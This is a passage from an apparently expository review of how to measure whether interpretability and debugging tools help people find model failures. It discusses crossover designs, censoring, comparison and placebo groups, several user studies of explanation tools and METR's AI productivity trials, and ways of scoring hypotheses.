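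Ten students finished both tasks. Group A averaged 8:51 on Tetris with the tool and 22:30 on NanoXML without it, so they were nearly 14 minutes faster with the tool. Group B averaged 14:28 on Tetris without the tool and 20:16 on NanoXML with it, so they were almost 6 minutes slower with the tool. Most of both differences comes from NanoXML being harder, which makes the tool look better in group A and worse in group B. Averaging the two differences cancels this effect and leaves a saving of about 4 minutes.

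Even that figure covers only the ten students who finished both tasks. Among everyone who finished Tetris, the averages were 12:42 with the tool and 14:14 without, and the difference was not significant. It became significant only when Parnin and Orso restricted the comparison to those ten, whom they called high performers. They concluded that the tool helped experts with the easier task. But restricting the comparison this way repeats the mistake of averaging over successes. Group B had the tool for NanoXML and group A didn't, so the tool may have affected who finished both tasks and therefore who counted as an expert.

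A crossover also cancels practice effects if both groups improve equally between sessions, but it can't cancel what people learn from the tool itself. Someone who has used a tool to find a misleading parameter name may check the names in the next session without the tool, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the first sessions, but then they lose the benefit of having each person in both conditions.

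Having each person work both with and without the tool also shows how its effect differs between people. In *VERA*, where everyone answered questions both from raw files and from the dashboard, the median time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds with the dashboard. Seven of the ten participants were faster with it (*p* = 0.064). The two who had been most accurate with the raw files kept their accuracy and roughly halved their time. One of the weakest took 20 seconds longer but went from no correct answers to two, an improvement that would look like a decline if only time were measured.

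### One failure is one failure

Thirty people investigating Gemma's trouble with parameter names would give a fairly precise answer about that failure. They would give almost no information about whether the tool helps with others, because its output may happen to suit this one. The uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the estimated saving ≈ τ²/*F* + σ²/*N*

where τ is how much the tool's true benefit varies from failure to failure (as a standard deviation), *F* is the number of failures, σ is the remaining variation between investigations, and *N* is the number of investigations. Recruiting more people reduces only the second part. If τ is 20 minutes, an experiment with two failures has a standard error of at least 14 minutes however many people take part. With sixteen failures this minimum drops to 5.

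Parnin and Orso's study used two faults. The tool ranked the faulty line seventh for Tetris and eighty-third for NanoXML, but the low rank may not explain the poor result on NanoXML. When they moved the line up to sixteenth for some of ten new students, those students took 18:30 on average, against 15:12 for the students with the original list. That difference was not significant either, and two faults are too few to show why the tool was useful for one and not the other.

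Statistical models can account for hard items and slow people. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) timed six developers who wrote 36 short explanations, half of them with a writing tool. The tool reduced the average time by 24.4%. A mixed-effects model, which gave each developer and each item its own typical time, estimated a reduction of about 36.6% (*p* = 0.065). The two estimates differ partly because the model uses the logarithm of time, so halving the time on a short task counts as much as halving it on a long one. This model still assumes that the tool reduces time by the same proportion on every item. Researchers who want to measure how much the benefit varies must also let the tool's effect differ between items, which requires many more items.

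### Pointing to a fault or suggesting a cause

The students in Parnin and Orso's study often reached the faulty line without recognising it. Of the ten who clicked on it in the tool's list, only one stopped using the tool then, and the others continued for another ten minutes on average. Parnin and Orso also describe a more successful experiment with Whyline, a tool that lets people click on part of a program's display and ask, for instance, why a rectangle is blue. In that experiment, 20 participants looked for two real faults in a large program, and those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger.

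*Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) compared two debugging aids, candidate fault locations and candidate hypotheses. Twenty developers from a graduate course each worked on three small web programs with one fault apiece. Each developer had no aid for one program, two locations for another, and two hypotheses for the third. In each pair, the first suggestion was wrong and the second was right. Participants had 7 minutes to watch the program run, 10 minutes to read the code and 20 minutes to edit it, and they wrote down their hypotheses at each stage.

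Developers fixed the fault in 16 of 20 sessions with candidate hypotheses, 13 of 20 with locations, and 11 of 20 without any aid. Hypotheses therefore raised the success rate from 55% to 80%, about one and a half times. Alaboudi and LaToza report that hypotheses made people six times more likely to succeed, but that figure is an odds ratio of 6.24, adjusted for experience, technical knowledge and the program. Locations made no significant difference.

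They found no significant difference in debugging time. But the times they report for each program are medians over only the developers who succeeded, which can be misleading, as in the invented example. On one program, two of six unaided developers succeeded, in a median of 13.5 minutes, while five of eight developers given candidate hypotheses succeeded, in a median of 18.1 minutes. Restricted means might have shown that the hypotheses saved time, but with so few people the estimate would have been very uncertain.

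The written hypotheses also make it possible to distinguish failures of diagnosis from failures of repair. Developers with a correct hypothesis by the end of the reading stage had about five times the odds of fixing the fault as those without one. But in 6 of the 20 sessions that ended without a fix, the developer already had a correct hypothesis at that point. One of these developers correctly explained that the program was treating a collection of page elements as a single element, but then edited an unrelated part of the code.

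Highlighted words and error slices are more like the locations in this experiment, which didn't help. A tool that states a cause is more like the candidate hypotheses, but one of the two hypotheses in this experiment was always right, because the researchers took it from a correct answer on the programming site Stack Overflow. By contrast, the activation descriptions that Karvonen and colleagues studied almost never stated a cause.

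### Measured and self-estimated savings

Asking people whether a tool saved them time takes much less work than timing them. *CLEAR* (2025), which presents a tool that uses an LLM judge to list a model's recurring errors, included the question in a questionnaire for 12 users. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) also recorded times. Four people used its visual debugging system on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, and reached the goals of two tasks in 40, 36, 22 and 30 minutes. Nobody did the tasks without the system, so these times can't show whether it saved time.

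The four participants rated how much time the system would save in their everyday work, and their ratings ranged from neutral to very high. The fastest participant, who was also the least experienced, gave the highest rating. He reached the same conclusions as the others, but his analysis was shallower. Another said he couldn't really tell yet. The researchers had trained the models and logged the data beforehand, and one participant pointed out that the time saved would depend on how long this set-up took.

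People's estimates of how a tool changed their working time can get the direction wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers and 246 tasks in projects the programmers knew well. The programmers defined each task first, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI tools for it. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks where they could use AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

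The programmers also supplied the measured times, reporting how long they had worked on each task and usually recording their screens. People can apparently report fairly accurately how long a task took, but they are much worse at estimating how long it would have taken without the tool, which they never observe. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than the slowdown itself.

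METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR regards these figures as very weak evidence about the size of the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also completed fewer of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none. These unfinished tasks are censored observations too, and they are concentrated in the no-AI arm. METR thinks the missing tasks are largely those where AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger. A trial of an interpretability tool could have the same problem once engineers relied on the tool.

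People may give more cautious estimates when they know about the gap between belief and measurement. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier findings in mind.

People can also become more confident in a hypothesis without its quality changing much. In Yan and colleagues' study, seven of the ten people with the system were highly confident that the evidence supported their final hypothesis, compared with none of the ten without it. The coders gave full marks for evidence to seven people with the system and six without it.

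### Timed tests of language-model tools

No published experiment appears to have timed people looking for a language model's failures with and without a tool that reads its activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) came fairly close. It presents a tool that ranks SAE features by how often a text classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. Five PhD students each spent 30 minutes using the tool to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic. They had example questions to guide them, but the study couldn't measure time to discovery because it gave them no particular failure to find and had no comparison without the tool. Their comments suggest that time might go into working out whether the model or the label was wrong. Some found features with high error rates but could see too few words around each activation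 to tell. The human evidence for *DECODE*, which diagnoses faulty feature labels, consists of case studies with three experts.

Timed comparisons exist for tools that display what an AI agent did. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display of agents' action logs with the plain text logs. With the display, people answered 95% of questions correctly and took 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the text logs. Some questions asked where an error was or what had caused it. But they were multiple-choice questions about a log the experimenters had selected, so participants didn't have to find the failure or think of a hypothesis themselves. The study measured how quickly and accurately people read logs, which may be a small part of a real investigation.

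*AgentStepper* (2026) set a more open task, asking participants to find a fault in RepairAgent, an agent that corrects software. Three of five people with the new debugger found it, compared with only one person in the control group. The fault was in the software around the language model, which reported code changes that it hadn't made, so the result is little evidence of how well people find failures in the model itself. *DiLLS* (2026), which tested a tool for diagnosing multi-agent systems, didn't ask participants to repair the failures because that would have taken too long. It also had no ground truth for their answers, so even exact times would not have shown how long people took to reach a correct hypothesis.

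Another option is to fix the time and measure what people achieve in it. In *Insights Generator* (2026), participants had up to 90 minutes to improve the software around an AI agent, using a report on the agent's past runs. They didn't know which system had written the report. The baseline was the original agent, which had passed 22 of 50 tasks. A fixed time limit removes censoring, because everyone has a result when the time is up. But that result depends on participants' skill at making repairs as well as on their diagnosis, and the two can't be separated unless participants also hand in their hypotheses. Experiments with AI agents use a similar limit, usually set in tokens or queries instead of minutes.

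## What the tool is compared with

Someone who finds a failure in 50 minutes with a tool might have found it in 40 without it. To see whether a tool helps, experimenters calculate its uplift, the difference in a measured outcome between investigators who have the tool and comparable investigators who don't:

uplift = (average outcome with the tool) − (average outcome in the comparison group)

The outcome might be the share of people who find the failure, or the share of their hypotheses that are correct. A tool's uplift depends on the comparison group, so the tool can look very helpful against one group and useless against another.

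### Four comparison groups

The table shows what four useful comparisons would look like for Gemma's mistake about the range of `randomNum`.

| Comparison group gets | In the Gemma case | What uplift over this group shows |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | A chat window and their usual methods | Whether adding the tool to ordinary work helps |
| Raw inputs and outputs | The prompt and 30 responses, marked right or wrong | Whether the tool adds anything to the examples that come with it |
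| A simpler tool | Five guesses at the cause from another language model | Whether the more complicated tool is worth the trouble |
| A placebo | Activation descriptions from an unrelated prompt | Whether the content of the tool's output helps |

An engineer deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to see it compared with no tool. But a tool usually comes with a selection of examples, a neat display and some training, any of which could help by itself. Giving the comparison group the same examples without the explanations controls for the selection.

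A simpler tool can be a strong baseline. A list of guesses from another language model takes little effort to produce and, as Karvonen and colleagues found, may already contain the answer. Experimenters can also strengthen the comparison group by giving it more of something easy to provide, as Minder and colleagues did when they let the agent without their tool ask extra questions.

A placebo looks like the tool's output but carries no information about the failure. Experimenters can make one by shuffling the explanations, so that each input appears with the explanation of a different one (which is also a way to check an automated grader). Suppose that 60% of people find a failure with the real explanations, 55% with shuffled ones and 40% with none. Then

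uplift over no tool = (60 − 55) + (55 − 40) = 5 + 15 = 20 percentage points

Only 5 of those points come from the content of the explanations. The other 15 might come from participants spending longer on each input, or trying harder because they think they have help.

Shuffled explanations can also mislead people. If 60% of people found the failure with the tool, 40% with no tool and 30% with the placebo, the tool would beat the placebo by 30 points but no tool by only 20. A tool could even beat its placebo and still be worse than no tool, so an experiment with a placebo group needs a group without explanations too. The shuffling also has to be hard to notice, and people would notice a description about baking next to an animation script.

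### Dog classifiers without a comparison group

Three studies of image models, published between 2020 and 2023, show how much depends on these choices. The earliest, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience of machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and a map of the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the prediction. They then rated how ready the model was to sell, from 1 to 5, and gave a reason.

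One model worked properly. The researchers broke a second by scrambling its training labels and a third by resetting its last layer to random values. They trained a fourth on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, so that it could identify the breed from the background instead of the dog. In a fifth condition, they tested the working model on breeds that were not in its training data.

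Participants firmly rejected the models that predicted the wrong breeds. When the labels were scrambled, the median rating was 1 or 2, depending on the kind of map, and most participants said they had based their decision on the predictions rather than the maps.

The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps. The researchers tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training, so its predictions probably looked fine. These are the average ratings:

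| Kind of map | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People rated the defective model much lower than the sound one when they saw gradient maps, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, or SmoothGrad maps, which average gradient maps over noisy copies of the photograph. They did not when they saw Integrated Gradients maps, which add up the sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the photograph. So some maps probably did help people notice the problem with the backgrounds, though Adebayo and colleagues point out that participants were less certain about the defective model than about the others.

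The study can't show uplift, because it describes no group that rated the models from the predictions alone. The finding that people relied mainly on predictions comes from the reasons they gave, which may be incomplete.

Asking people to rate whether a model is ready for sale is also an indirect way to measure whether they have noticed a defect. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

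### A grid of images as the rival

Sixt and colleagues asked people which attributes of an image mattered to the model, and compared two explanation methods with a very simple one. They generated pictures of two abstract animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. They arranged the training data so that colour helped to tell the animals apart when the legs were ambiguous. Block shape correlated with leg position but added no information. Background and posture were unrelated to which animal was shown.

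The researchers checked what the model had learnt by changing one attribute at a time. The prediction flipped about 42% of the time when they changed the legs, 7% for colour, 4% for shape and 3% for background. Although the rates for shape and background were similar, changing the shape tended to move the model's score in a consistent direction, while changing the background moved it at random. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape are relevant and that background and posture are not.

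The simple method was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the model's output from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. Before the main study, the researchers tried the grid on 50 people and analysed 43 of them. Of those 43, 86% recognised that the legs mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did. This check was useful because no other method could have done better if everyone had succeeded with the grid.

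In the main study, 80 people used the grid. Another 80 saw counterfactuals, rows of images in which an animal gradually changes in ways that shift the model's prediction. The last 80 saw concepts, groups of images with highlighted regions that correspond to patterns the researchers extracted automatically from the model's activations. Everyone saw the same number of images and judged five attributes as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept.

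| Attribute | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The uplift of the counterfactuals is 52 percentage points over the concepts, 34 over guessing, and less than 4 over the grid, where the difference is not significant (*p* = 0.44). If the experiment had compared only the two sophisticated methods, the counterfactuals would have looked like a great success, even though most of the difference came from how badly people did with the concepts.

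The small overall difference also combines larger differences on individual attributes, which went in opposite directions. Counterfactuals helped people recognise that the legs and colour mattered, but made them worse at ruling out the background. The images caused some of this trouble, because the background changed very slightly as the animal changed. Of the 21 people who mentioned this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. The researchers had not planned the comparisons by attribute, but they did correct for making several of them.

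The study's exclusions may make the two sophisticated methods look better than they are. It dropped people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which removed 9 of the 80 people with the grid, 18 with counterfactuals and 21 with concepts. If the explanations themselves caused the confusion, the results leave out the people they confused most.

### Hypotheses from random errors

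Johnson and colleagues asked people to write their own hypotheses about an object detector's natural failures rather than choose from a list of five attributes, which investigators don't usually get. They compared two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, with a random selection of the detector's errors. Both tools find error slices by grouping similar images. Domino measures similarity with a separate model trained on images and text, while PlaneSpot uses the detector's own activations.

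The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 images, with the errors outlined in red, and described for each group the kind of image the model seemed to handle badly. Of the 60 groups in total, 40 came from the tools and 20 were random. Three people saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

Participants knew that an algorithm had produced each group, but not which one, and the display was always the same. The random groups therefore acted partly as a placebo, since they looked like a tool's output but had no deliberate pattern. They still showed real mistakes, and people could sometimes work out a correct hypothesis from them.

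The researchers checked each hypothesis on other images, using a threshold of 20 percentage points for the accuracy gap. They wrote rules for deciding which images fitted a hypothesis. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photograph had to show at least one person, and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. The researchers who applied the rules didn't know which tool had led to the hypothesis or how often the model had failed on the images.

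The automatic search for matching images tended to return clear views, which are easier for the model. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all photographs with broccoli. The researchers therefore used the 100 best matches for each object as the baseline, so that the same bias affected both sets of images. They found at least 15 images for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44.

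Of the hypotheses checked, 35% were correct with random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Domino's 38-point improvement over random errors was significant (*p* < 0.001), but the 14-point improvement from PlaneSpot, which uses the detector's own activations, was not (*p* = 0.38). The difference between the two tools was not quite significant (*p* = 0.059), so the study is weak evidence that using a separate model, as Domino does, works better than using the detector's activations.

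The researchers repeated the check with two other ways of choosing the images:

| Method of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | Domino's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 35% | 49% | 73% | 38 points |
| Comparison with all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 33 points |
| Same comparison, with a search that found more matching images | 48% | 67% | 89% | 41 points |

The share of correct hypotheses varies a lot between methods, but Domino's uplift varies much less. This is a practical advantage of uplift over a score alone, because subtracting one group's score from the other's removes any bias that affects both equally.

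The 44 missing hypotheses may be a problem, because nearly twice as many are missing for each tool as for the random errors. Counting them all as wrong would give about 30% for random errors, 35% for PlaneSpot and just over 50% for Domino, so Domino would still be more than 20 points ahead of random errors. The significance tests also treat the hypotheses as independent, although only 15 people wrote them, so the results are probably less certain than the *p*-values suggest.

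Participants often made mistakes by trusting a description because it fitted the images they saw. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images in a tool's group and 9 of the 20 in a random group. But among the tools' groups, the number of matching images was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses from the tools.

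Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools look for errors. If a tool showed people 20 photographs of giraffes with zebras, nearly all of which the model got wrong, most would blame the zebras, even if the model did well on hundreds of similar photographs that the tool had left out. People also saw different patterns in the same images. All three people wrote equivalent hypotheses for only a quarter of the tools' groups of images, and all three disagreed on 30%.

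Several participants wanted to see more images, and one wanted to use them to test a hypothesis. The study didn't allow this, but a working engineer could look at more images. The study's results are therefore about first hypotheses, and an investigator with time to look for counterexamples might reject many of the wrong ones.

### Professionals, crowd workers and realistic tasks

Sixt and colleagues recruited people with a degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them an average of £11.45 an hour, including a bonus for each correct answer. Participants watched three training videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Because the animals were invented, nobody had relevant knowledge beforehand and everyone could become an expert within minutes. The researchers estimated that comparing one method with their grid this way would cost about £1,400, which makes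 groups of 80 affordable.

The drawback of this control is that engineers bring knowledge to their work, and that knowledge can change how useful a tool is. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study could often see for themselves that the model had predicted the wrong breed. The researchers point out that people might rely less on predictions in a field they don't know. Someone debugging a model that reads medical scans may need help telling a right answer from a wrong one, and might find a map more useful.

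Two experiments with professional fraud analysts show how much the details of a task can matter. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts decided whether to accept or decline payments that an online retailer's model was uncertain about. Depending on the condition, they saw only the payment details, the details and the model's risk score, or the details, the score and an explanation. Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, probably far more than the analysts would normally see.

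Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, built on that experiment but changed the parts that differed from the analysts' real work. They reached very different conclusions, finding no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods added anything useful. Two of the researchers, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that the analysts made no better decisions with explanations than with the model's prediction alone.

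The analysts were judging payments, not looking for model failures, so this is only indirect evidence about debugging. It does show that using real experts and real data isn't enough to make an experiment realistic. The earlier study used both, but its conclusions did not hold after changes to the design that Amarasinghe and colleagues call seemingly trivial.

Chen and Talwalkar also describe an experiment on matching documents, a stand-in for finding suitable reviewers for a scientific paper. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents, without explaining the model, led to better decisions than either the score alone or the standard explanations. Such an aid is a good comparison for an interpretability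 tool, because people may need help with the task more than an explanation of the model.

Professionals are hard to recruit, so studies that use them tend to be small. Each of the fraud experiments had three analysts, who had to take time away from their regular work. Collecting many decisions from each analyst can give a precise result for those three people, but three others might use the explanations differently. The user study in *HiBug2* had four participants. If a tool had no effect, all four people in a study of that size would still do better with it one time in sixteen by chance. Studies this small can reveal problems with a tool and suggest why people struggle with it, but they can't measure its uplift with any confidence.

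### From image models to language models

A larger study of a language-model tool may also leave the question of debugging open, because it tested people with a quiz instead of measuring debugging. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a website that lets beginners look inside models such as Llama-3.1-70B. The website uses the logit lens to show the likely words at each layer, and lets people drag an activation from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. The study compared it with Transformer Explainer, another interactive teaching tool, and then gave all 61 participants a 13-question quiz.

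The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The confidence interval for the difference of 1.22 runs from 2.78 in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the study doesn't show which tool taught more. It also doesn't show how much either tool taught, because every participant used one of them and nobody took the quiz beforehand.

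The quiz covered general knowledge, such as the fact that a language model produces text one token at a time. Someone could pass it without knowing why Gemma gets the range of `randomNum` wrong, or find by trial and error which parameter names cause the error and still fail the quiz.

With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer. Investigators also write new prompts to test hypotheses, but the study's tasks didn't include finding a failure, so its results can't show whether these prompts would have led to one.

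In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, nine of the ten who finished the exercise saw something potentially interesting in the logit lens. They had much more trouble designing experiments to test whether it was a general pattern, which suggests that beginners might get stuck at that step.

None of the three image studies tested a language model. Lincroft and colleagues describe the research on how people use interpretability tools as mixed and drawn mostly from applications outside language models. They also mention an experiment in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on the topic of language models fell in every condition, including the one with no lesson. What works for other subjects may therefore not work for language models.

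Some of the lessons from the image studies seem to apply to text too. Texts chosen because the model failed on them could mislead people in the same way as photographs chosen for that reason. If people can easily see that an answer is wrong, a tool that only tells them so will add little.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. People can look over 50 pictures of Peeky and Stretchy quickly, but reading 50 long conversations might take hours, so a tool could help more. But people without a tool can also do more with a language model than with an image classifier. They can ask it to explain itself, or reword a prompt and see what changes, as the agent did with Gemma's parameter names. The image studies don't show which difference matters more.

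A direct test could give people a natural failure of a language model and an hour to explain it. One group would have only a chat window, another would also get a list of guesses from a second model, and a third would get the chat window and descriptions of the model's activations. A fourth group would get descriptions from a similar but unrelated prompt. If the third group did better than the first but no better than the second, the descriptions would be helpful, but the guesses would help at least as much and take far fewer resources to produce.

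## What makes a hypothesis good

Comparing groups of investigators requires a score for the hypotheses they produce. Most of the experiments described so far measured only whether a hypothesis was correct. But a correct hypothesis, such as "Gemma's answer depends on the code in the prompt", may not help anyone fix Gemma's error with `randomNum`. The table separates seven qualities of a good hypothesis. Each example is a hypothesis about this error that has one of the qualities but lacks another.

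| Quality | Question | A hypothesis that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is it correct? | "The surrounding animation code causes the error." Clear, but false |
| Specificity | How much does it rule out? | "The wording of the code affects the answer." True, but almost any result would fit it |
| Coverage | How much of the failure does it account for? | "The error occurs when the parameters are called `max` and `min`." Specific, but it misses the errors with `upper` and `lower` |
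| Novelty | Does it add to what the reader already knew? | "Gemma gives the wrong range for this function." True, but the investigation started from it |
| Clarity | Would two people apply it to new cases in the same way? | "Gemma goes wrong when names are misleading." True, but people may disagree about whether `range` and `offset` mislead |
| Perceived helpfulness | Does a reader think it would help? | "Renaming `max` to `a` lowers the error rate." It predicts well, but may look trivial |
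| Predictive usefulness | Does knowing it improve someone's predictions? | "Gemma picked up bad habits in training." It may sound helpful, but it doesn't say which edit will remove the error |

A hypothesis's truth and coverage depend on the model, while its novelty, clarity and both kinds of usefulness also depend on the reader. One group's ratings of those reader-dependent qualities may therefore not hold for another group.

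### Accuracy and frequency

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding behavioural differences between two language models, such as a model before and after further training. One method uses SAE features and the other uses only language models. Each takes both models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts and generates hypotheses such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers".

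An LLM judge then tests every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It sees the two responses in random order and says which fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. Nobody tells it which model the hypothesis is about. Two scores follow:

frequency = (pairs where the judge picks a response) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where it picks the predicted model) / (pairs where it picks a response)

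Frequency is a measure of coverage, and accuracy is a measure of truth, with 50% being what a coin toss would give. Earlier work, including Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, combined the two by reporting how much more often a behaviour appeared in one model than in the other. In Kempf and colleagues' notation, that score is

combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

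A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same score as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

The difference matters for a version of the Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. These are three of the hypotheses that the language-model method produced, with the combined score worked out from the other two:

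| The fine-tuned model... | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined | Interestingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| often makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 | 3.33 |

The combined score ranks the harmful advice last, although a developer would surely want to hear about it first. The perfect accuracy was measured on only 17 pairs (3.4% of 500 prompts), so the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%.

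Three language models rated the hypotheses for interestingness. They were told to assume that each hypothesis was true and rate how valuable it would be if confirmed, so a false hypothesis could get full marks. The harmful-advice finding scored 2.67 in one version and 4.33 in the SAE method's version, which adds that the model often presents such advice as a "simplified or overly confident solution". The raters were told not to reward writing style, but Kempf and colleagues think this framing may have raised the rating. The SAE version is also more specific, which the raters were supposed to reward.

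The same three models rated how abstract each hypothesis was, from 1 for those about particular characters to 5 for those about general attitudes. When the team compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one method produced the hypothesis that the newer release "uses tables", and the other that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. The first scored 3.0 and the second 1.33, though both describe the same change. A text search confirmed the change, finding tables in 0.7% of the older release's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's. Neither a high nor a low score is good in itself, since the hypothesis about characters is easier for a program to check, while most readers would find the one about tables easier to understand.

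Scoring hypotheses one at a time cannot reveal what a method missed, so a method can score well without finding the behavior that experimenters planted. The team also tried a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Their hypotheses were instead that the model's answers were shorter and more repetitive, which was true, and one such hypothesis was 97.3% accurate. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to bringing out the assumption, and even on those, both the original and the trained model made it less than 7% of the time.

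The same experiment shows that a hypothesis can seem clear until someone has to apply it. Two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women". The judge decided that one assumed a female user and the other did not. The judge was inconsistent, but the hypothesis also doesn't say whether advice for women in general counts as assuming a female user.

### Predicting without explaining

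A hypothesis can be true, cover most cases and predict very well without teaching anyone anything. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for finding which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The method trains an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. A regression then selects the SAE features that best predict the outcome, and a language model turns each feature into a hypothesis by describing it in words.

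Something gets lost between a feature and its description, and the team works out how much. Let *Z* be 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score is the difference the feature makes to the average outcome:

*S*(*Z*) = | average *Y* when *Z* = 1 − average *Y* when *Z* = 0 |

Let *Ẑ* be 1 when the text fits the description. Then

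| *S*(*Ẑ*) − *S*(*Z*) | ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[*Ẑ* = 0], Pr[*Z* = 0])

Recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of texts and has a separation of 0.40, and recall and precision are both 0.8. Then δ is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so the description is guaranteed a separation of only 0.18. A description that sounds right can therefore lose more than half of the feature's information about the outcome, though this is the worst case and the real loss may be much smaller.

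On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses remained significant when tested together on new texts, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. Testing them together is meant to reward distinct ideas, because a hypothesis that only repeats another adds nothing to the regression. But at least four of the 15 significant hypotheses about restaurant reviews concern rude or badly behaved staff, so the test doesn't filter out all repetition.

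HypoGeniC predicted the review ratings slightly better than Movva and colleagues' method, explaining 77.5% of the variance against 75.5%. One of its best hypotheses was that a low-rated review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". This explained 67% of the variance by itself but, as Movva and colleagues point out, it essentially restates the rating. Their method found that reviews mentioning food poisoning averaged 2.32 stars lower than the rest, nearly as large a difference as the 2.42 for disappointment. Food poisoning explained only 2% of the variance because so few reviews mention it, but a restaurant owner would learn far more from that finding than from the hypothesis about disappointment.

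For Gemma, the equivalent hypothesis would be "it gets the range wrong when it misunderstands the function". Anyone who could see the misunderstanding could predict the errors almost perfectly without knowing about the parameter names. Predictive tests have to rule out such hypotheses, for instance by asking for predictions before the model has answered, as Karvonen and colleagues do with edited prompts.

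Movva and colleagues measure novelty by testing whether a hypothesis still has predictive power in a regression that includes earlier findings. For the speeches, those findings were 300 phrases that a previous study had linked to one party or the other. Of 33 significant hypotheses, 28 still improved the prediction. Adding the hypotheses to the phrases raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen speech from one party scores higher than one from the other.

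This is a sensible way to measure novelty relative to a list, but it doesn't measure whether a reader would be surprised. One of the method's significant hypotheses, that Democrats are more likely to criticise the Republican leadership, would probably surprise few readers.

### Hypotheses about learning to play Diplomacy

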